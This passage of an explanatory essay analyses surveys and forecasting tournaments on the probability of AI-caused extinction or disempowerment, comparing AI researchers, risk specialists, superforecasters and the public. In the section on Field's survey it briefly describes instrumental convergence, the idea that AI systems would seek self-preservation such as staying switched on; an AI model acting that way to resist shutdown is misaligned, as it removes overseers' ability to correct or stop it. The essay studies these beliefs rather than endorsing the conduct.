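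Naming a way the disaster could happen may make it easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction is if humans can't control advanced AI, which would warrant a higher probability.

Adding "within the next 100 years" lowered the mean by 1.8 points, which is the right direction, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

In the long-run impact question, the mean probability for the worst category was barely more than half as high as in the direct questions. It should have been at least about as high, because that category includes anything "extremely bad" and respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist. A likely reason is that people who have to divide 100% among several outcomes give some to each, which leaves less for the worst one, while a direct question is only about the disaster.

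This difference even affects how opinion appears to have changed over time. On the long-run impact question, the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. On the direct question about AI advances, the mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. A reader who saw only the first result would conclude that researchers had become less worried, but the second shows almost no change. The 2022 group for the direct question had only 149 people, but a fall of a third should still have been visible.

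Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of the survey for building the question around extinction. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents considered everyday risks from AI, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. Comparing the two halves' answers to the long-run impact question would show whether the order of the questions matters.

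AI Impacts describes the 5% result as robust across the four questions. That's fair with respect to the subject of the questions, since the medians differ by at most a factor of two. But all four questions use percentages, and none includes a list of rare events, so their agreement doesn't show what would happen if researchers answered in odds.

### Extinction and disempowerment

News reports often shorten the ESPAI result to a 5% chance of extinction, but the direct questions combine extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment. A researcher who gives 0.1% to everyone dying and 9.9% to humans permanently losing control of their future should give the same answer, 10%, as one who gives 10% to everyone dying and 0% to loss of control.

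These outcomes also have different causes. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Humans live all over the world in very different circumstances, so even a disaster that destroys a civilization could leave survivors who adapt. An argument for disempowerment doesn't have to explain this, because people could gradually hand important decisions to AI systems and become unable to take them back, without any single disaster. Evidence that people are becoming dependent on AI might reasonably raise someone's estimate of the chance of disempowerment a lot, but barely change their estimate for extinction.

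Katja Grace says in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that the team deliberately chose the broader wording to cover futures that amount to the end of humanity even if some people are still alive. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests the share is low. Some respondents mentioned other kinds of disaster in their comments, and in Grace's experience AI researchers more often express concern about problems other than extinction. Grace and colleagues still argue, from the similar medians, that most of the "extremely bad" answers refer to extinction or something equally permanent and severe. That would rule out milder disasters, but it doesn't separate extinction from disempowerment.

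The XPT's numbers are easier to interpret because it had separate questions on extinction and catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's people. The specialists' median forecasts for AI causing these outcomes by 2100 were 3% for extinction and 12% for catastrophe. Forecasters can evidently distinguish between levels of severity when asked about them separately. Splitting ESPAI's outcome into two questions could clarify what its 5% means. Until then, it's misleading to compare that 5% with the XPT specialists' 3% as if both were estimates of the same thing.

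### Would trained forecasters change their answers too?

Grace disputes the suggestion that AI researchers who say 5% really mean something like 0.0001%. Someone with a tiny probability in mind who felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see why they would enter 5%. Many respondents also gave much higher numbers, with one in ten putting at least 25% on extremely bad outcomes. If 5% really means a tiny probability, these higher answers need explaining too, and it would be strange for the true distribution to have many answers above 10% and few near 5%. Grace accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may represent much smaller numbers, but correcting those would not change the median and would hardly change the mean.

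This is a strong argument against the whole-numbers explanation, but a weaker one against the possibility that respondents had no settled number. The public's median for extinction from any cause was also 5%, which is also too high to be one in a million rounded up, and it still fell to 1 in 15 million. People can therefore abandon a high estimate even if it wasn't a very low one misreported.

Grace also notes that the public result is a single, extreme finding. This is the best reason for caution, because surprising results from one survey often shrink when researchers repeat the survey.

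Grace also argues that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, the people who have thought most about AI risk should have already seen such examples and lowered theirs. Instead, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. But people who find AI alarming are also more likely to spend time thinking about it, so this comparison can't show how examples would affect any one person's answer.

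There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect among the XPT's forecasters. Many of the specialists had worked out their views before the tournament, and superforecasters have a lot of practice with probabilities. The participants also discussed their forecasts for months, whereas a survey respondent may spend a minute on a question. Grace and colleagues suggest that expertise and quantitative training might reduce the effect among their respondents too.

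Wording could matter a great deal even if it affected specialists much less than the public. Suppose odds and examples lowered the specialists' median for AI extinction by a factor of 100, from 3% to 0.03%. That effect would be 6,000 times smaller than the one on the public, but still larger than the whole gap between the specialists and the superforecasters, who gave 0.38% when answering in percentages.

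Superforecasters have also practised mostly on questions with mid-range probabilities. When 80,000 Hours asked which group to trust, Karger said that there is very little research on whether anyone is accurate at very low probabilities. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to forecast rare or unprecedented events. Some of the tournament's answers also suggest this limitation. Grilo (2024) found in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* that 7 of 163 forecasters in the tournament, including six superforecasters, gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly zero. Taken literally, zero means that no evidence could change their minds, so they were presumably rounding, which is also what the public does under the whole-numbers explanation.

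The XPT's participants may also have been anchored, because the tournament showed them a list of earlier estimates of AI risk, many of them around 5%. In their initial private forecasts, AI specialists gave a median of 6%, close to the numbers on the list. Superforecasters started at 0.5%, so the list clearly didn't lead both groups to the same estimate. It may have influenced the specialists more, or it may have raised both groups' forecasts, with superforecasters who would otherwise have said 1 in 100,000 choosing a number closer to the published figures. The specialists may also have held views near 5% already, since some of the earlier estimates came from people in their field. There is no way to tell which explanation is right because the tournament had no comparison group that didn't see the list.

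### An experiment on experts

A fairly cheap experiment could settle most of this. The organisers would randomly assign specialists and superforecasters to one of four versions of the same question, which would ask for percentages or odds, with or without examples. A further group could see a list of more common events, such as a die landing on five, to test whether answers depend on which events are listed. The groups could be small because the effect in question is so large. LEAP's 60 superforecasters would provide 15 people for each of the four main versions, which should be enough to detect a hundredfold change, though not a twofold one.

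The same people should also estimate some rare risks with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. This would show which version produces the most accurate answers, and that version would deserve the most trust on AI. Karger admits that it's a big leap from these risks to ones without known frequencies, and proposes intermediate questions, such as the chance that lightning kills a random person 50 years from now.

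In September 2024, Karger said that the institute had not yet repeated the public experiment with experts or superforecasters. It was running a larger study of low-probability forecasting, led by Pavel Atanasov, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others. LEAP began the following year, and it is unclear whether it has published such a test on its panel. If specialists' answers stayed near 3% in all four versions of the question, the public result would have little bearing on their forecasts. If the examples lowered their answers, policymakers could no longer treat the specialists' 3% as a measured belief, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would need the same check.

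## The case for trusting specialists

People without a settled view of a question tend to form one from its wording. The argument for trusting specialists is that someone who has worked on AI for years should be less influenced by the wording and should also know more.

### What specialists could know

The case for trusting specialists is strongest for forecasts of what AI will be able to do in the next few years. A researcher who trains models has a good idea of why they fail at a task and whether more data and computing power would probably fix the failure. Researchers also hear about results before publication and about stalled projects. Staff at leading companies may use a system for months before its release, so they have already seen some of what outsiders are trying to forecast. Outsiders can't make up for this missing information by reasoning better.

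Knowing a subject doesn't always help people predict it, though. In the paper on the 2016 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues mention a long-term study by Philip Tetlock in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They still see grounds for optimism about AI researchers' forecasts. Progress in computer hardware, solar energy and some areas of AI has been very regular over long periods, and people who follow such a trend can extend it. This helps much more with a forecast about transcribing speech than with one about human extinction, which has no trend to extend.

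People close to the technology can differ greatly from everyone else in what they expect of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

| Belief | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of the respondent's current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |
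| Average share of the respondent's own work that AI could do by 2030 | 28% (workers) | 75% |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, states that in August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff from every department. The adults, unlike the staff, could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. The analysis left these people out. Counting them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the share of adults who expect one from 39% to between 31% and 34%, slightly widening the gap with the staff.

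According to Park, the two groups largely agree about what AI can do today. This is evidence against the simplest explanation based on inside information, that staff know of abilities the public hasn't heard of. Staff may instead have learned how quickly each generation of models improves on the last. The report's own interpretation is that the two groups differ in their experiences of AI rather than in their theories of the economy. Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and that the link is about equally strong. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median implied growth of the US economy in 2030 was 5.4% for the adults and 17.1% for the staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference.

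The two groups' answers about their own work are hard to compare because they have different jobs. An AI company employs many programmers and very few nurses or roofers, so AI could probably do more of its staff's work than of the average American's, even if everyone agreed about AI's abilities. A programmer who has watched AI take over most of their coding has real evidence of what AI can do, but may wrongly assume that other jobs will follow at the same speed. The Nobel question is a fairer comparison because everyone was forecasting the same thing.

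Even there, knowledge is only one possible explanation for the gap. Another is selection into the field, since people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to an AI company, and people who stop expecting it may leave. A third is selection into the survey, which occurs if the people who answer differ from those who ignore it. All three could contribute, but only knowledge gives a direct reason to put more weight on what specialists say.

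### Specialists who disagree with one another

In 2016, researchers with similar knowledge of AI gave different forecasts, which suggests that such knowledge does not largely determine what people predict. The ESPAI respondents had all published at the same two machine learning conferences in the previous year, yet those who had studied as undergraduates in Asia predicted a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America predicted a 50% chance within 74 years. For China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 and 76 years.

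Grace and colleagues also give the number of years until the combined forecast for each job reached 50%:

| Work to automate | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

Asian and North American researchers gave almost the same forecast for truck drivers, where everyone could see how far the technology had come. Their forecasts were ten years apart for shop staff and 64 years apart for all occupations. AI research was the only job on the list that every respondent knew firsthand, and European and North American forecasts for it differed by more than 40 years.

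Nobody has explained the regional gap. Selection into the survey probably didn't cause it, because respondents and non-respondents were about equally likely to have studied in each region. Whatever the cause, the overall date depends on the make-up of the field. A survey with more researchers from Asia would have produced an earlier date, even if the respondents knew no more about AI.

Seniority did not predict respondents' HLMI forecasts either, whether measured by years since starting a PhD or by citations. If the information that matters came with experience, senior researchers' forecasts should have differed. A defender of specialists could reply that useful knowledge in a fast-moving field comes from current work, which a second-year student may know better than a famous professor.

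When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced its LEAP panel, it reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Either building AI gives people little extra foresight, or what the builders learn quickly reaches others who follow the subject closely. The panel is not a good test of inside information, because few of its members work at the leading AI companies. Putting Anthropic's questions to LEAP's experts would be useful, because they would be a much better comparison group for Anthropic's staff than the general public.

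Specialists don't differ from the public in a consistent direction. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes a survey by Toby Walsh in which AI specialists put the 50% date for HLMI at 2061 and robotics specialists put it at 2065. Readers of a news article about an AI system that had beaten professional poker players put it at 2039. Those readers had chosen to read about an AI success, so they were not typical of the public. Still, the specialists in Walsh's survey gave later dates than the non-specialists, whereas in the Anthropic survey the staff were the ones who expected rapid progress.

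### How people come to be specialists

An early survey shows how much forecasts can depend on which specialists are invited. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. Their definition of HLMI was easier to meet than ESPAI's, since a machine only had to do most human professions as well as a typical person.

| Group | Responses | Median date for a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean probability of existential catastrophe, given HLMI |
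|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |

The groups' expected dates for HLMI are within ten years of each other, but the highest probability of catastrophe is four times the lowest. Attendees of the philosophy conference often doubted claims of easy progress, and they expected HLMI at about the same time as the two mainstream technical groups, yet they thought catastrophe was two to three times as likely. Expecting AI sooner therefore does not fully explain the higher risk estimates.

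The overall mean was 18%, but 72 of the 170 responses came from attendees of the AGI conferences. Without those responses, the mean would have been about 12%. The AGI attendees were also the most likely to respond, probably because Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted their conferences and announced the poll there.

A 2018 survey found a similar split. Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached randomly chosen attendees at two mainstream AI conferences and one on human-level AI, and 164 completed the questionnaire. The conference a person attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast, after accounting for occupation, region of residence and gender. Those at the human-level AI conference expected earlier dates and were more certain about them. They may have known more about the subject, but people who think human-level AI is centuries away are also unlikely to attend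 a conference on it.

The same problem is more severe for people who work on existential risk. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in that field asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let their answers be published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among the researchers surveyed in ESPAI.

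Part of the difference may come from the question, which covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, not only AI. One respondent mentioned nuclear war after a collapse of civilization, and another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. The safety leaders also expected powerful AI soon, with a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AI that could automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. But people with earlier dates gave only slightly higher risks (the correlation was −0.25), so dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

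These 59 people have probably thought harder about AI catastrophe than almost anyone. But they also built their careers around this danger, and few would do that if they considered it negligible. This selection alone can produce a large gap between specialists' estimates and other people's, even if nobody learns anything new after choosing a career. Suppose that among 1,000 computer science students, 100 put the risk of catastrophe at 25% and 900 put it at 2%. A fifth of the worried students go into AI safety, and so do 1% of the others. The safety field then has 20 worried people and nine unworried ones, so its median estimate is 25%, while the median among everyone else is 2%.

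This doesn't make the safety leaders wrong. The worried students may have had good reasons for their concern. Doctors who specialise in a disease usually thought it important before they trained, and they are still the right people to ask about it. Unlike doctors, who find out whether their patients recover, nobody working on extinction has had a forecast tested. Selection can also push estimates down. Someone who believed that AI research had a one-in-four chance of ending in disaster might well leave the field, and the people who remain have a reason to believe the danger is remote.

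To tell whether specialists' forecasts differ from the public's because of what specialists know or because of who chooses to enter the field, researchers would need to survey people before they enter it and again some years later. A company could do this cheaply by surveying new staff in their first week. If their answers already looked like those of long-serving colleagues, most of the gap with the public would come from who enters the field. None of these surveys followed people over time like this.

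### Who answers the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in the 2023 ESPAI and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them are written from the perspective of people who fear existential risk, and that some require respondents to assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the survey's questions about extinction don't specify a mechanism. Some critics also distrust AI Impacts' funding, part of which has come from organisations connected with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

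Müller and Bostrom had already met refusals like Dietterich's. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI and a former keynote speaker at one of their conferences, refused to fill in their questionnaire and called it "a waste of time". They then pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to answer. Only three did, too few to show whether non-respondents were more sceptical than those who had answered.

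Katja Grace's reply to the critics, published by AI Impacts, begins with the response rate. An analysis of 199 surveys on various subjects found a median rate of 26%, but it would predict only about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. ESPAI got 15% in 2023 from a list nearly that long, and a similar survey of AI researchers published in 2025 got 4%. These comparisons show that the organisers did a decent job of getting people to answer, but not that the answers are representative. A 15% response rate is enough only if people's reasons for ignoring the email are unrelated to their opinions.

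Grace has some evidence about why people didn't respond. In 2022 the team sent invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its fear of AI catastrophe. The response rate was about the same with each logo. In 2023, around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could have seen only the first three pages, and extinction first comes up on the third, so few can have left because of it. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Only 12 people did, and two of them said it was partly because they objected to the consequences of such research.

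People from the AI safety community are probably more eager to respond, as Grace accepts, but there are too few of them to affect the median much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and that group must include many people who don't work on safety.

Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because of a general habit of not doing extra work for strangers, and suspected that the people who do answer are more junior. The 2016 data support that suspicion. According to Grace and colleagues, respondents had been in the field for 8.6 years on average and had about 2,700 citations, compared with 11.1 years and 4,500 citations for non-respondents. This difference probably had little effect on the forecast date for HLMI, since neither seniority nor citations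 predicted it. The 2016 analysis did not test whether either predicts estimates of risk.

Mitchell also objected that the organisers had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. The criticism is fair if the survey is meant to represent everyone with expertise on AI's effects. Many researchers in AI ethics think talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as discrimination, so including them would probably lower the risk estimates somewhat. The survey would also no longer measure only the opinion of people who publish technical work on AI.

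However unrepresentative its respondents are, the survey disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. Grace argues that the survey is valuable partly because people used to say this. In 2023, 38% of respondents, or about 1,000 published researchers, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Even if every one of the roughly 15,700 people who didn't respond would have given a lower number, those 1,000 would be more than 5% of everyone the team could reach. It is less certain that the typical AI researcher would put the chance of such outcomes at 5%, though the evidence for large-scale bias is thin.

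### Specialists in AI or in its dangers

ESPAI respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%. This is the best evidence against selection into the survey, but it is a problem for the specialist view. "A little" meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times, and an example of "very little" was not being able to remember thinking about it. These people can't have worked out a careful estimate beforehand, so their 5% tells us little about what expertise adds. Dietterich similarly told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents carry out any careful analysis of the risk.

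Who counts as a specialist also depends on the question. Someone who has published a paper on image recognition is a specialist on that subject and perhaps on AI progress in general, but much less clearly on how AI could cause a catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested how well AI experts know the research on catastrophic risk from AI. The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded.

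Field asked survey respondents how familiar they were with several technical terms, including "instrumental convergence" and "scalable oversight". Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, compared with 58% for scalable oversight and 33% for the AI alignment problem. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that this is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

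Respondents who knew these terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, although the correlation was only −0.23. Field suggests that much of the scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research, as the specialist view would predict.

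The causation could easily run the other way, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The AI safety researchers in the sample may also account for part of the correlation. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Judging by the reported percentages and averages, the sample included only seven or eight safety researchers, and most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study.

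Knowing a term is also an imperfect measure of knowing an idea. Of all respondents, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. This is close to the meaning of instrumental convergence, but fewer than half as many respondents knew that term well or fairly well. Unfamiliarity with the safety literature also didn't stop most respondents from taking the subject seriously, since 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

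Field also found that the worried respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts, and that the safety researchers in particular knew less about the harder ones. A good forecast of AI catastrophe probably requires understanding both how the systems work and how they could go wrong, and a specialist in one may not understand the other.

Field also tried to change people's minds. Each respondent read a randomly assigned passage, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a news article that didn't mention existential risk, and rated the same statements before and after. Concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold stable worldviews that resist new arguments. The evidence is weak, because only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 per passage, and a few minutes of reading is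 far less exposure than the years specialists spend on a subject.

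## The case for trusting generalist forecasters

People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to become AI risk specialists, so specialists' high estimates are hard to interpret. Superforecasters earned their title by forecasting other things accurately, whatever they thought about AI. Their supporters argue that this record should also make them better at forecasting human extinction.

### A record of accuracy

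Generalist forecasters' track record comes mainly from a four-year competition that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started in 2011 to get better predictions of geopolitical and economic events. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited online volunteers who easily beat more than 25,000 other forecasters and also beat intelligence analysts. Tetlock and Mellers named the most accurate 2% of the volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams.

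Superforecasters' accuracy seems to reflect more than luck. Karger told 80,000 Hours that research shows they stay accurate over time on short-run questions, such as who will win a foreign election or what the price of gold will be. By contrast, if 10,000 people guessed coin tosses, the top 2% would look gifted but do no better than anyone else the following year.

Superforecasters also do well as a group. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives their combined forecasts a score of 0.146, compared with 0.195 for regular forecasters, where lower is better. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) used data from a large, multi-year competition to compare prediction markets with polls of forecasting teams. The two systems did about equally well, but small elite crowds beat larger ones under both, so who was forecasting mattered more than how the organisers collected the forecasts.

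Tetlock interviewed the best forecasters and concluded that mindset predicts success better than expertise does. Good forecasters allow for chance, treat nothing as settled and change their minds when the facts change. Thinking this way may be harder for someone who has spent ten years warning about one danger.

Karger makes the more modest claim that ordinary people's forecasts were as accurate as experts' in some domains, or maybe more accurate. This shows that specialists don't automatically forecast better, but it isn't a reason to ignore them.

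### Base rates

A forecaster with no inside knowledge can start from a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in similar cases, and then adjust for whatever is unusual about the new case. The set of similar cases is called the reference class.

This works well for natural threats such as asteroids. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If the chance of natural extinction were *r* per century, the chance of surviving this long would be

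P(survival) = (1 − *r*)^3000

With *r* at 0.1%, this comes to only about 5%, so the true risk per century is probably lower than 0.1%. (The argument is a little weaker than it looks, because only a species that survived could be around to make it.)

There is no such record for AI, and the answer depends heavily on the reference class. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for events that have never happened, shows how much. It estimates the chance of the event in the next case as 1/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of past cases without the event.

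| Reference class for AI | Cases so far without extinction | Estimated chance next time |
|---|---|---|
| Centuries of human existence | 3,000 | 0.03% |
| Major new technologies (assuming there have been 200) | 200 | 0.5% |
| Centuries shared with machines more capable than people | 0 | 50% |

The 50% reflects only a lack of data, so it isn't a forecast. But the table shows that base rates favour a low estimate only if AI resembles earlier centuries or earlier technologies, and people who fear AI deny that it does. The generalist's best answer is that every new danger seems unlike the others to those who study it, and most predictions of unprecedented disaster have been wrong. That is a good reason to start with a low estimate, but how far to raise it depends on arguments about AI itself.

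Forecasters in the XPT used this kind of reasoning. Hadshar, who wrote up its AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes teams that pointed to a long history of overoptimistic predictions about AI. Others emphasized how hard it would be to kill nearly everyone. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that there are about ten thousand uncontacted people, who don't depend on the rest of civilization.

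### How the tournament worked

Karger and Tetlock applied for funding in 2021, soon after the philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his personal estimates of the risks to humanity. People cited Ord's numbers widely, but Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey to compare them with. From June to October 2022, they had 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists forecast the same risks.

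About 500 people had applied, and analysts used their publications and work history to decide who counted as a specialist and in what. Karger calls the result a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project. The organisers had advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum, among other places, which may partly explain why 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

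There were 59 questions. Everyone had to answer the central ones about catastrophe and extinction, along with a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, on subjects such as spending on AI. The forecasting took place in four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and specialists with specialists from every field, and revised their forecasts.
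3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of specialists, and the members debated and revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts, and its members could update a final time.

Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners got cash prizes. The organisers also set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accuracy on the shorter-run forecasts.

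A bonus for being right about 2100 would not motivate participants, so for dates after 2030 they gave their own forecasts and were also rewarded for accurately predicting what the superforecasters and the specialists would say. Hadshar describes the long-run forecasts as incentivized for this reason. But Karger told 80,000 Hours that the results mainly use participants' own forecasts, which earned them nothing directly. The 3% and 0.38% figures are therefore what participants said they believed after months of discussion, with no money at stake on those numbers.

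### What the two groups predicted

The overall medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the AI figures from Hadshar, and the figures for nuclear war and natural causes from the tournament's full report. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
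|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 1 |

The specialists' median forecast for extinction by AI is a quarter of their median for an AI catastrophe, and for superforecasters the share is a little under a fifth. Dividing one median by another is crude, but it suggests that the groups roughly agree on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to kill almost everyone. If so, different views about whether people in remote places such as the Sahara would survive can't explain much of the gap between their extinction forecasts, and the groups disagree mainly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all.

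The AI specialists and superforecasters also differ more, in relative terms, about the near future. For extinction by 2030, the specialists' median was 0.02%, 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. For extinction by 2050, the medians were 1.1% and 0.03%, a ratio of about 37, and for 2100 the ratio was 8. The gap in percentage points grows with later dates because both groups' estimates rise.

Four months of argument changed little. Between the first stage and the last, the AI specialists' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%, so the specialists' median went from 12 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times. Karger warns against reading much into this, because the usual significance test assumes independent forecasts, which people who debate in teams don't give. Dropout also makes the change harder to interpret, since 51% of the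 specialists and 19% of the superforecasters left before the end. Karger thinks the final medians are still representative, because those who stayed hardly changed their minds.

The quality of the debate varied a lot. Karger, who read along, thought some exchanges were excellent and others sounded like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In comments quoted below Hadshar's post, one participant complained of a teammate who believed that only God could end the world, and another recalled forecasters who thought an event more likely to have happened by 2030 than by 2050. A few answers like these barely affect a median, but they make the tournament a poor test of whether careful argument could bring the groups closer to agreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which the institute had 22 people with opposing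 views concentrate on AI alone.

Despite the gap, superforecasters and specialists both gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when asked, after the tournament, to imagine dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of the risks. Hadshar's explanation is that they think AI deserves less money in total than nuclear war but is underfunded at the margin.

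### Whether the gap is special to AI

If specialists overrate the importance of their own subject, AI specialists should give higher numbers for AI than other specialists do. The 3% median comes from 29 AI specialists. Grace and colleagues give the same 3% for the wider group of 59, which includes nuclear and biological specialists. If both figures are right, the 30 or so who don't work on AI probably had a median near 3% too, since a much lower one would have lowered the group's median. This inference is shaky, because the two figures could be the same calculation described in two ways. But if it holds, the nuclear and biological specialists' forecasts about AI were much closer to those of the AI specialists than to those of the superforecasters.

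This may be because the specialists had all decided to work on threats to civilization, and many had contact with the effective altruism movement and its members' worries about AI. Neither pride in their own subjects nor knowledge of AI would explain it.

Specialists' forecasts of extinction were 7.4 times as high as generalists' for nuclear war, almost the same ratio as the 7.9 for AI. The institute says that the two groups were furthest apart on AI and most similar on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and decades of public research describe what they do, so the novelty of AI can't be the only reason specialists give higher numbers.

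Superforecasters and specialists also disagreed about biological risk. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for biological catastrophe, but notes that this disagreement was substantial. The superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance of catastrophe from engineered or natural pathogens by 2100, and a 0.012% chance of extinction. In their forecasts, AI is about as likely as disease to kill a tenth of humanity, and about 30 times as likely to kill everyone.

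The groups agreed only on asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes. Karger had expected that specialists might be worse at small probabilities and give high numbers for everything, but this result counts against that. It fits the argument about base rates much better. Specialists' estimates are six to eight times higher except where there is a usable historical rate, which both groups use to get the same answer.

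People who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of biological and nuclear risk, so part of each person's AI estimate seems to come from beliefs that aren't specific to AI.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

The tournament also ranked forecasters without waiting until 2100, using their intersubjective accuracy, which is skill at predicting other people's forecasts. The method of rewarding this skill is called reciprocal scoring. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) argues that questions about existential risk need measures like this because feedback on real accuracy comes slowly.

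Asking people to predict opinions can encourage them to predict events, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains. Suppose several teams have to guess one another's answers without communicating. They need an answer that everyone will expect everyone else to choose, and if each team believes that the others are trying to be accurate, the natural choice is the most accurate answer it can find. This only works if the teams are predicting the right people's opinions, because somebody guessing what a random passer-by thinks about a difficult subject might do best to say 50%.

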